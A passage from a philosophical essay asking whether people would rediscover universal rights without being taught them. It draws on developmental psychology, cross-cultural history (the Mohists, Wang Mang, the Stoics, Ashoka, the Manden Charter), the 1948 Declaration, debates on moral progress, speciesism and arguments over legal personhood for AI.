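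Without such a test, the best guide is how much teaching children have had when each ingredient of universal rights appears. Concern for others needs the least teaching. *When revealed after the fact, selfish intentions undermine prosocial actions in 5-year-olds* (Dotson and Tomasello, 2026) summarises research from several cultures in which toddlers comfort people in distress and help them reach their goals, increasingly without prompting. By the age of three, children also protest when someone harms a third person. Hardly any of the teaching they have had by then can have been about rights.

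The idea that other people owe you something, which Gewirth could not derive from needs and logic, may also appear early in childhood. Federico Rossano and colleagues (2011) had a puppet take or throw away people's belongings. Two-year-olds objected when the things were their own, and three-year-olds also objected on behalf of someone else. These children apparently treated the owner as having a claim on the puppet. But it was a claim about property, and a planter could feel it just as strongly when his slave ran away.

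Willingness to give up an advantage for the sake of fairness appears later and less reliably. Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) offered sweets to 866 pairs of children in seven countries. One child in each pair could accept an unequal division or pull a handle so that neither got anything. In every country, children came to reject offers that gave them less than their partner. Only in the United States, Canada and Uganda did older children also reject offers that gave them more. Objecting only to getting less would give slaves a reason to resent slavery, but not their owners.

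Psychologists have seen general principles about everyone's rights only in people who have had a good deal of teaching. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg asked people whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and ranked their reasons in stages, with appeals to rights that hold whatever the law says near the top. John Snarey (1985) reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found such reasoning in some people in nearly every city studied, but in none of the traditional village societies. Snarey thought Kohlberg's scoring missed principles that villagers expressed in other ways, such as through duties to the community, so the scoring may partly explain the result in the villages. Even in the cities, most adults never reached that stage. Three-year-olds will often tell a puppet to give back what it has taken, but people don't reliably conclude at any age that nobody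 may own another person.

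## Whether separate societies arrived at universal concern

For most of history, people in China, the Mediterranean and the Americas knew little or nothing of one another's moral ideas. If people can work out universal principles from ordinary emotions and true beliefs, several of these societies should have done so separately.

Constitutions on every inhabited continent now list universal rights, but this does not show whether people would think of them again if they were lost, because merchants and missionaries carry principles from one country to another, and empires impose them. The alphabet is also widespread, yet hardly anyone has thought of it independently. Nearly every alphabet in use descends from one that people in or near Egypt devised almost four thousand years ago, and it spread because it is useful and easy to learn. A map of where people use alphabets today would not show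 this common origin. People in Mesopotamia and Mexico did invent writing itself without any contact, so a population that lost writing could probably invent it again.

Duties of kindness and government policies are also easy to mistake for universal rights. But a duty of kindness gives a slave no claim on his master, and the next ruler can reverse a policy.

### Two Chinese cases

Mozi, a Chinese thinker of the fifth century BC, taught that people should care about other people's families and states as they care about their own. His followers, the Mohists, opposed wars of conquest and helped small states defend their walls. They asked critics to imagine a man leaving for a dangerous war who must entrust his parents, wife and children either to a friend who puts his own family first or to one who cares about everyone alike. They argued that even a man who mocks impartial concern would choose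 the second friend. He probably would, but this shows only that he wants other people to be impartial, just as Kant's borrower wants other people to keep their promises.

In another, better argument, the Mohists noted that everyone condemns a man who steals peaches from an orchard, and condemns him more if he steals an ox or kills its owner, yet gentlemen praise a ruler who attacks a whole state. They wrote that such rulers killed those who resisted, tied up the rest, and put the men to work as grooms and convict labourers and the women to pounding grain. The Mohists were applying a familiar rule against theft and murder to the treatment of foreigners, without Greek or biblical influence.

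The Mohists considered impartial concern a demanding duty, but they did not describe it as a right. They defended it by pointing to its benefits and to the will of Heaven, which feeds everyone. They also accepted rulers and ranks. The Confucian philosopher Mencius objected that loving everyone alike amounts to having no father. The Mohist school died out within about three centuries.

In AD 9 Wang Mang, a regent who had just taken the Chinese throne, banned the sale of land and slaves. In his decree, he complained that earlier rulers had allowed markets where slaves stood in pens like cattle and horses. This violated the principle in the Confucian classics that human beings are the noblest of all creatures. Gregory of Nyssa objected to slave markets for a similar reason more than three centuries later, and he is very unlikely to have heard of Wang Mang.

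The ban was limited, because owners could keep the slaves they had. Wang Mang also meant it to weaken the great landowning families, and he gave it up after three years when it met resistance. Meanwhile, his government enslaved whole households for illegally casting coins. But in AD 35, after Wang Mang's death, the emperor Guangwu cited the same moral principle when he ordered that anyone who killed a slave should not receive a lighter punishment because the victim was a slave. People in China had therefore reached part of the idea of equal human worth on their own, and had used it to protect slaves, without concluding that nobody should be enslaved.

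### Stoics and Buddhists

When asked where he came from, the Greek philosopher Diogenes is supposed to have called himself a citizen of the world. The Stoics developed the idea. In the second century AD, the Stoic Hierocles pictured each person at the centre of a set of circles, with close family in the nearest and all humanity in the furthest. He advised people to keep drawing the outer circles inwards, for instance by calling their cousins brothers. The Mohists in China had recommended something similar more than five hundred years earlier, so this is a good example of two societies separately arriving at universal *concern*.

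For most Stoics, too, universal concern was a duty of kindness. Seneca told a friend to eat with his slaves and to remember that they were human beings, but he owned slaves himself. Stoics thought that only a person's own vices could truly enslave him, so they had little reason to demand abolition. The Roman jurist Florentinus wrote in a legal textbook that slavery makes one person the property of another "contrary to nature", but Roman courts went on enforcing it. Alcidamas and the Essenes came closer to a right to freedom, but they and the Stoics all belonged to one Greek-speaking world, so they cannot count as three independent discoveries.

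Ashoka, who ruled most of India from about 268 to 232 BC, had his principles carved on rocks and pillars. In one inscription he regretted his conquest of Kalinga, where by his own figures 100,000 people died in the fighting and his army deported another 150,000. In others he called all people his children, promised medical care for humans and animals, urged respect for every religious sect, and told his subjects to treat slaves and servants properly.

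These were policies of kindness from a ruler who compared himself to a father, and they gave his subjects no claim against him. He kept the death penalty, and in the same inscription where he regretted the war, he warned the forest peoples that he still had the power to punish them. His ideas came mainly from Buddhism and other Indian traditions, but he named five Greek kings whose lands his message had reached, so India and the Mediterranean were not completely separate.

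### A disputed charter and a refusal without one

The Manden Charter would be the best evidence for independent discovery if anyone could date it. By tradition it comes from the time of Sundiata Keita, who founded the Mali Empire in West Africa in the early thirteenth century. In the version that hunters' brotherhoods recite, the speakers declare that every life is a life and that slavery is over throughout Manden, the empire's heartland. If the traditional date is right, the charter declared a universal right more than five hundred years before the French declaration.

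But scholars first wrote this version down in the twentieth century. Another version, which reciters and researchers put together in Guinea in 1998, requires only kindness towards slaves. Masters must not mistreat them and must give them a day of rest each week. Medieval evidence also counts against the claim that Mali abolished slavery. Mansa Musa, a later ruler of Mali, took many slaves with him on his pilgrimage to Mecca in 1324. About thirty years later, the Moroccan traveller Ibn Battuta went home from the region with a caravan that was taking some six hundred enslaved women north. The anthropologist Jean-Loup Amselle is among those who suspect that modern ideas of human rights shaped the text. UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural organisation, listed the charter as cultural heritage in 2009, but the listing does not establish how old the words are.

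The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow, in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), describe peoples who rejected slavery without declaring a principle against it. On the Pacific coast of what is now Canada, fishing peoples raided their neighbours for slaves, who in some places made up as much as a quarter of the population. Further south, the Yurok and other foragers of northern California kept few or none. Graeber and Wengrow doubt that food supplies explain the difference, since captives could have done the hard work of gathering and grinding acorns. They think the Californians deliberately set themselves apart from their northern neighbours and took pride in working for themselves. They retell a Chetco story from Oregon in which invaders enslave the inhabitants and grow fat and lazy, until one night the slaves leave.

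The motives are uncertain because most of the evidence comes from outsiders who wrote long after the customs began. The Yurok also held some people for debt. But if Graeber and Wengrow are right, a society can do without slavery even if it has no universal principle against it. A Yurok man could think it shameful to live off a captive's work without thinking that captives further north had any right to be free.

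### What most moral codes share

A search for famous examples favours societies that left texts and lets the searcher pick the ones he likes. The writer C. S. Lewis collected quotations from many civilisations for *The Abolition of Man* (1943) because he thought their moral codes broadly agreed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that the quotations illustrate this claim but do not establish it.

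It is better to choose the societies first, as Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) did in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*. They chose 60 societies to limit the effects of common ancestry and contact, though they accept that this does not remove them. They think morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and looked for seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They read 3,460 paragraphs by anthropologists and other observers and found 962 cases in which people judged one of these behaviours good or bad. People judged it good in 961 of them. The exception came from Chuuk, in Micronesia, where some people admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid.

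Respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies and helping family in 78%, but fair division in only 15%. Curry and colleagues may have undercounted fairness, because they left out general praise for sharing. In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) extended the survey to 256 societies with software that counts words such as "clan", "give-and-take" and "birthright". They again found most of the seven values in most societies. But the method is crude, because in paragraphs that people had already classified, the software flagged family values 579 times where the human readers had found them only 138 times.

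Even if every society held all seven of these values, that would not be evidence that they recognised equal rights. Marcus, the Roman slaveholder, could hold all seven. He loves his daughter, pays his debts, would fight for Rome, defers to the consuls, splits an inheritance fairly with his brothers and never steals another man's slaves. Curry and colleagues counted favouring one's own group and going to war to defend it as moral values, and they counted a ban on theft even if it protected only group members. They also mention that societies differed over what people could own, including whether they could own "each other". Alfano and colleagues quote a report that among the Bedouin, stealing an enemy's cattle was "not robbery but an exploit to be proud of".

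Paul Bloom, commenting on the first survey, suggested that a ban on hitting people without cause might be more basic than bravery or respect for property. He was confident that a stranger who punched someone in the face would be in trouble anywhere. That may be true, but people who agree that the stranger did wrong could still disagree about whether an owner may hit his slave.

Trade may make people's values less partial to their own group. In *Market exposure and human morality*, Enke studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial peoples and found that universalist values were more prominent where communities traded with one another and used money. He considers the evidence that trade causes this tentative. If trade does cause it, such values could have developed independently in many places. But trade also gave Liverpool's merchants a reason to buy and sell people, so it can hardly be enough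 by itself to produce universal concern.

### The declaration of 1948

The United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights is a test of whether people from different traditions accept the principle of universal rights once they know it. This is a weaker test than independent discovery, which was impossible by 1948 because educated people everywhere had heard of the rights of man.

UNESCO tried to find out in 1947 by sending a questionnaire to about 150 thinkers and institutions. Mahatma Gandhi replied that he had learned from his illiterate but wise mother that all rights come from doing one's duty. The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-shu wrote that the Chinese term for "rights", literally "power and interest", dated only from the nineteenth century, though he thought the idea was present in the old belief that a people may overthrow a tyrant. Jacques Maritain, the Catholic philosopher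 who introduced the published replies, told a story in which supporters of opposed ideologies amazed someone by agreeing on a list of rights. The supporters said that they agreed "but on condition that no one asks us why".

People have often cited this story as evidence that every culture contains human rights in some form. The anthropologist Mark Goodale, who searched the archives for *Letters to the Contrary* (2018), found that this was largely a myth. Most replies came from Europe and North America, and nearly all were from men. Some respondents doubted that universal rights existed at all, so they had not even agreed on the list. The commission that drafted the declaration declined to circulate the survey's results and was little influenced by them. The American Anthropological Association's board was also sceptical, warning in 1947 that what one society calls a human right might be antisocial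 in another.

Maritain's remark describes the diplomats better. In one draft of the first article, human beings were "endowed by nature" with reason and conscience. Brazil's delegates wanted to add that God had created human beings in his image. Peng Chun Chang, the Chinese delegate, objected that China had a large share of the world's people and its own traditions, and that he was not asking anyone else to adopt them. The Brazilians withdrew their proposal, and the committee also dropped "by nature". Chang had earlier suggested adding the Confucian virtue of *ren*, a feeling for one's fellow human beings, which the drafters translated rather poorly as "conscience".

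Forty-eight countries voted for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 and none voted against it. Saudi Arabia, South Africa and six communist states abstained. Most Africans and many Asians lived under colonial rule and had no vote. Two of the leading drafters, P. C. Chang of China and Charles Malik of Lebanon, had doctorates from Columbia and Harvard, so neither came to the principle of universal rights from outside the Western tradition.

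Their agreement still matters, because people who borrow a principle can take it further than those they borrowed it from. The Indian delegate Hansa Mehta persuaded the drafters to change "all men" to "all human beings". *A genealogy of emancipatory values* (Smyth 2020) follows Elizabeth Anderson in describing opposition to domination as partly a worldwide response to Western imperialism. Smyth also thinks this opposition was not widespread before 1948 "at the absolute earliest", and Moyn puts the breakthrough for human rights almost thirty years later. Smyth compares the idea that people at the bottom of a hierarchy ought to be free from domination to Einstein's claims about time, which are as recent and as foreign to earlier common sense. If the comparison is right, we should expect independent discovery of the idea to be slow and patchy, just as we would not expect to find relativity in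 ancient China.

### Progress or neckties

The American philosopher Michael Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, uses the comparison with science to argue that moral truths are objective. By liberalism he means recognising people's moral equality, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion. Slavery was once widely accepted and is now illegal in every country. Judicial torture, duelling, colonial empires and bans on women voting have also disappeared or declined. He argues that these changes cannot be random drift, because they fit together, have continued in one direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. He thinks the best explanation is that liberalism is true and people are gradually discovering this.

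Huemer does not expect early societies to have agreed about morality. The ancient Egyptians and the Iroquois had different accounts of how the land was formed, but astronomers in Egypt and Japan now accept the same one. In morality, he thinks, each generation contains a few people who recognize some of the errors of their time. John Locke defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, and later reformers could build on his position. On this account, if people forgot the idea of equal rights, they would rediscover it, but this might take many centuries, and no one person would have to see the whole truth.

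Scott Alexander's *Contra Huemer On Morals* replies with an imaginary dialogue. One speaker, Berenice, points out that important people in France, China and Nigeria all wear neckties, and nobody thinks this proves that neckties are objectively correct. The countries copied one another, just as India took its parliamentary system from Britain. She adds that Huemer, looking back from 1750 on three centuries of growing empires, could have concluded that colonialism was a moral truth. Her opponent, Achitophel, answers that liberal changes form a coherent pattern. Berenice says that changes in clothing do too, since rulers have gone from Louis XIV's jewelled heels to plain suits. She argues that finery stopped being a good sign of rank once ordinary people could afford it, and that growing wealth may have changed morals too. She thinks people in the American North found it easier to oppose slavery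 because they could not grow cotton.

The necktie comparison defeats any argument from spread alone. But it does not show that reasons played no part in the spread of equal rights, because people risked death for those rights and their opponents had to answer arguments for them, and neither was true of neckties. The point about cotton is weaker. If Drescher is right, Britain gave up the slave trade while its slave colonies were expanding, so it resisted a considerable temptation. Berenice ends by conceding that concern for others may always have been the value that would win if "all else had been equal", which is close to saying that people would recover it whenever they became safe and rich enough.

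Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, proposes a cause that could operate separately in every society. He says that all nomadic foragers observed by anthropologists share meat and do not let one man order another about, because most people dislike being bullied and join together to stop it. Farming allowed much larger societies, in which rulers with armies were harder to resist, but whenever ordinary people have gained power they have tended to demand better treatment. Empathy then helps to extend this treatment to others. Cofnas argues that neither self-interest nor empathy tracks moral truth, so the worldwide trend is not evidence for or against Huemer's view.

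Foragers provide the best evidence for repeated discovery, because they lived as far apart as the Amazon and Australia. They discovered equality among members of their own group, mainly among men, and many of them fought their neighbours constantly.

Cofnas himself describes a case in which self-interest was not enough. In 1780 an enslaved woman called Bett heard someone read out the new Massachusetts constitution, which declared that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. She had presumably always wanted to be free, but the constitution gave her a claim that a court could enforce. Cofnas may also be wrong that self-interest cannot lead people to moral truth. Arvan (2021) argues in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism* that Cofnas's explanation is incomplete. If moral rules are the ones that sensible people would adopt for mutual protection, as some philosophers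 believe, people who pursue their own interests could discover them.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also thinks the trend fits better with the view that there are no objective moral truths. As Cofnas summarises him, countries that trade and share information come to share values too, and those values are liberal partly by accident. Cofnas disagrees that this is an accident, but he accepts that the trend has mostly concerned equality *within* countries. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% thought the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% thought it spent too little, although aid made up less than 1% of the federal budget. Cofnas concludes that no society's mainstream treats outsiders as genuine equals. Foreign aid is a severe test, though, because a universal right not to be owned does not require anyone to share their income with the world,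 and most of the 57% would presumably be appalled if their government enslaved foreigners.

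## Whether the principle covers every sapient being

Anyone who believes in human rights cannot consistently exclude foreigners, because foreigners are human. But there might be nonhuman beings who can reason, and some humans cannot. Ordinary sympathy often conflicts with stated principles in these cases, so they are a good test of whether people treat the sympathy or the principle as their value.

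The Universal Declaration of Human Rights says that all human beings "are endowed with reason and conscience", but newborns have neither. So "all humans have rights" and "all sapient beings have rights" are different principles, though both cover nearly every adult.

John Locke distinguished between a person and a man in a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He defined a person as "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection" and can think of itself as the same being at different times, and a man as an animal with a certain kind of body. Locke retold a story about an old parrot in Brazil that answered a prince's questions sensibly. He thought people who heard a parrot reason would call it a very intelligent parrot, not a man, but would still call a creature with a human body a man even if it had no more reason than a cat. By Locke's definition,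 though, the parrot would be a person and the creature would not. Kant, who as a young man speculated about the inhabitants of other planets, likewise meant his moral law to apply to every rational being.

### An alien nobody likes

Suppose an alien lands outside a small town. It smells of rotting fish and walks like a spider, but it learns the language, keeps its promises and asks the townspeople not to put it in a tank. If only humans have rights, the townspeople may owe it kindness, but it has no claim on them. If all sapient beings have rights, it has as much right to be left alone as they do. Their sympathy will not help it much, since people can be slow to help even other humans they see as outsiders, as football supporters are with someone wearing a rival team's shirt.

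The British philosopher Bernard Williams defended giving humans special treatment in a late lecture. According to a summary quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, he said that philosophers who compare this outlook to racism are trying to "project human attitudes onto the universe". He argued that the universe has no attitudes about who matters, so there is no neutral viewpoint from which favouring humans is a mistake. He also imagined visitors from space who were superior to humans but disgusting. According to the teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, he thought that people need no justification for being partial to those who share their form of life, but that they should also care about other animals.

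The philosopher Julian Savulescu complained that Williams underestimated how much preferring human beings resembles racism. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends Williams against this and other criticisms. Williams had argued that racists usually backed up their preference with false claims about other races, whereas people treat "it's a human being" as a reason without any such support. That difference is real, but it may not excuse the preference, since a white Southerner who said only "he isn't one of us", and made no false claims about anyone, would still have been a racist.

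Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) imagines an advanced alien species and argues that, if it were moral, it would conclude that all moral agents are created equal and would not experiment on humans. If the aliens attacked instead, the only question left would be the one Williams asked, "Which side are you on?" But a soldier can answer that question without hesitation and still believe that he may not torture a prisoner, because choosing whom to fight for does not settle what a captured enemy is owed. Similarly, the visitor outside the town only wants to stay out of the tank, which does not require anyone to prefer it to their neighbours.

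### Human beings who cannot reason

A principle that gives rights only to sapient beings excludes some humans, such as a newborn baby or a forty-year-old man whose brain injury at birth left him unable to speak or plan. People feel very strong sympathy for the baby, but their sympathy for the man is much less reliable, especially if he lives in an institution and nobody visits. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than sixty thousand people, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded". The principle that all humans have rights therefore does more than describe what people feel, since it protects some people for whom others have felt very little sympathy.

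Philosophers who defend animals, such as Peter Singer, use these cases in what they call the argument from marginal cases:

1. Some human beings cannot reason any better than a pig can.
2. It would still violate their rights to use them in painful experiments.
3. So the right not to be used in this way does not depend on being able to reason.
4. It must depend on something else they have, such as the ability to suffer.
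5. Pigs can suffer too, so they have the same right.

One reply is that babies will be able to reason later. John Rawls, the American political philosopher, held that people qualify for justice by having a capacity, even if they have not developed it yet. This covers the baby but not the man, and Rawls put off discussing cases like his. Also, people who could become something do not usually have the rights of those who already are. A medical student, for example, may not prescribe morphine.

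Another reply is that the man belongs to a species whose members normally reason. Wolterstorff's comparison with a BMW that does not run answers this well. The philosopher Eva Kittay, who has a daughter with severe cognitive disabilities, bases the man's standing on relationships, since he is some mother's child. This explains why hurting him also wrongs his mother, but people would think it just as wrong to hurt him if she had died and no one remembered him.

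James Griffin, who based human rights on the ability to choose how to live, would have to reject the argument's second step. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, accepts a conclusion close to Singer's and argues that people ought to treat all sentient animals as ends in themselves.

A simpler answer is that being sapient is sufficient for having rights but not necessary. The visitor in the town has rights because it can reason, and the man in the institution has them on some other basis. Anyone who takes this view still has to say what that basis is. If it is the ability to suffer, pigs have it too, and if it is being human, Williams's critics will ask why that matters.

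Hardly anyone responds to the argument by deciding that babies may be used in experiments. People who have always said that humans have rights because they can reason give up that explanation, or look for exceptions to it, and still believe that babies have rights. For most of them, then, the value did not depend on the explanation. But they might still think that every sapient being has rights, since their response shows only that they do not think a being has to be sapient to have them.

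### Whether "humans first" is a feeling

Experiments suggest that people often put humans first because of reflection rather than fellow feeling. In six studies, Caviola, Schubert and colleagues (2022), in *Humans first*, asked people to choose between helping humans and helping animals. Most chose the humans even when the animals had equal or greater mental capacities. Many also thought that members of every species should put their own kind first, though some thought humans were simply worth more.

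Caviola and Capraro (2020), in *Liking but devaluing animals*, asked some of their 3,288 participants to rely on emotion and others to think carefully. Those asked to rely on emotion were less inclined to put humans first. Caviola and Capraro suggest that people like animals, especially dogs, but rank humans above them when they deliberate. Caviola and Wilks et al. (2025), in *Becoming speciesist*, found that children in the United States and Spain were less likely than adults to save a human over a monkey, regardless of the mental capacities of each.

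These were imaginary choices about animals, and nobody has tested how people would treat a sapient alien. Still, "humans first" seems to be at least partly a rule that people learn and apply on reflection. If so, people who forgot their principles might lose some of their preference for humans along with their belief in human rights.

### Principles that could demote humanity

Philosophers who state general principles about which beings matter may also fail to follow them fully. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026) criticize three recent books for this in their review essay *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*. They begin with two principles that many philosophers accept. Utilitarians commonly hold that we owe a being concern in proportion to its capacity for pleasure and pain. If each of the roughly ten billion billion insects has even a millionth of a human's capacity, their interests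 together outweigh humanity's more than a thousand times over. Kantians and others commonly hold that any being that can consciously deliberate as well as a human deserves at least equal rights. If AI systems can soon do this, there may be a great many of them, and they may want things that are bad for humans.

Jonathan Birch argues in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that people should take precautions to avoid causing gratuitous suffering to any being with a realistic chance of being sentient, including all adult insects. But the precautions need only be "proportionate", and he leaves it to panels of citizens to decide what that means. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong observe that no such panel would vote to raze London for the sake of the insects and other animals that die there. They also consider a panel that gives each species seats according to its numbers, its likelihood of being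 sentient and its degree of sentience. Insect representatives would outnumber human ones by about a hundred to one, even if insects had only a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience.

Jeff Sebo, in *The Moral Circle* (2025), takes seriously the ideas that all beings who matter have an equal stake in life, that insects may be among them, and that the value of lives adds up. Together, these ideas seem to require steering a runaway trolley at a human stranger to save two ants. Yet for the near future, Sebo mainly advises people to give themselves somewhat less priority. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong compare this to advising a murderous slave owner to beat and lynch his slaves "slightly less often". The anthropologist Webb Keane, in *Animals, Robots, Gods* (2025), trusts cultures to adapt their customs gradually and warns against reformers. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong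 answer that a culture can thrive by its own standards and still be terrible for some of the beings in it.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about what to conclude. One of them is tempted to think that humanity does not deserve its usual priority, and the other would rather change any principle that implies this.

It is sometimes right to change a principle because its consequences feel wrong. Most people feel horror at killing one patient to save five because the patient has a claim not to be killed. They can state this claim as a rule and accept it even when their own daughter is one of the five. When a slaveholder praised the golden rule but felt that it could not apply to his field hands, his feeling helped him evade the principle, because he could not justify the exception with a rule he would have accepted in their place.

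Birch's panels are closer to evasion, because they let humans judge a dispute between humans and everyone else. Sebo has a better defence, because he argues that people may favour those they have ties to and those they are best placed to help, and he could allow any other species to do the same. He also says openly that humans might one day have to live mainly in the service of others. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong suspect that he softens his claims partly because he expects readers to reject stronger ones. If so, he is allowing for his readers' feelings, and the mildness may have little to do with his own.

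Insects are a problem for anyone who adds up welfare, but much less so for someone who believes in universal rights, because insects are not sapient and a person's right not to be killed does not shrink as the number of ants grows. AI systems are a harder case, because the principle about sapient beings would cover them if they could reason and reflect on themselves. Humans would keep their rights if other beings gained the same ones, but they would lose a common argument for counting human interests above a cow's, which is that humans have more sophisticated minds. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to make this argument and then deny that a being with a still better mind would count for more than a human.

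### Rights for artificial minds

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, argue that an AI system could be a person even if it felt nothing. They rely on Rawls's view that people are full members of society because they have two "moral powers". One is a sense of justice, the ability to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. The other is the ability to form, revise and pursue an idea of what makes life worthwhile. They argue that neither power requires feelings, and that someone who felt joy and pain only faintly would still be everyone's equal. They also think it would be unjust to demand proof of sentience, because there is no agreed test for it and humans could not supply the proof either.

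Howells-Whitaker and Lazar do not think current AI systems have these powers, partly because the systems are much better at understanding moral questions than at acting on the answers. They also do not think artificial persons should have exactly the same rights as humans. "One person, one vote", for example, makes no sense for a system that can copy itself and merge the copies. But if AI systems did have the two powers, they think humans would owe the systems respect and could not choose to withhold it.

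Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, call AI personhood "both unjustified and disastrous". They think a natural person must have a unified consciousness that lasts over time and can feel good or bad. Locke also thought that a person must be capable of happiness and misery. Hoel and Aguirre argue that current systems are probably not conscious, given how they are built, and that any consciousness they did have would be the wrong kind, especially because frontier systems work more like swarms than like individuals. They also oppose giving AI the limited legal personhood that companies have, because they expect it to lead to further rights. Hoel, in *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026), adds that copied AI systems could soon outvote all humans, and that rights are by their nature freedom from control.

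The argument about consciousness concerns whether AI systems qualify for rights, while the argument about danger would apply even if they did. Copied software is a real possibility, unlike the mobs of freed slaves that Condorcet imagined. The danger is a strong reason to deny AI systems the vote, but someone could do that and still recognise their right not to be tortured.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe a being that reasons but feels nothing. This case separates principle from sympathy more completely than the alien does, because the alien suffers in its tank and this being has no feelings to sympathize with. Conversely, people may pity a chatbot that writes sad sentences but has no moral powers. Someone who would refuse to own the unfeeling reasoner is following a principle, while someone who sees no reason to refuse probably cared about suffering all along and used "all persons" as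 shorthand for beings who can suffer.

Nobody yet knows which kind of being an AI system is. *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) is about systems that people could reasonably think deserve as much consideration as humans, or far less. Giving such systems full rights may sacrifice human interests for things that have no interests, but refusing may mean treating persons as slaveholders did. Naaman and Pasquale (2026), in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, doubt that scientific tests alone can ever settle the question.

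Much of the opposition to AI personhood in 2026 has been about protecting humans. At least four American states now prohibit it. An Oklahoma bill's sponsor wanted to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Bryson (2026), in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, thinks that nobody can build an artefact that is a human's peer, and that giving legal responsibility to any easily copied machine would only give more power to the owners of capital. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* argues, however, that personhood might protect people, because a court could cut off a lawbreaking AI's access to computing power.

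Pope Leo XIV wrote in a May 2026 encyclical that AI systems lack consciousness and a moral conscience. The Pro-Human AI Declaration, which a wide range of organisations endorsed that year, opposes legal personhood for AI. It also says that nobody should design systems "such that they deserve personhood", which assumes that something non-human could deserve it.
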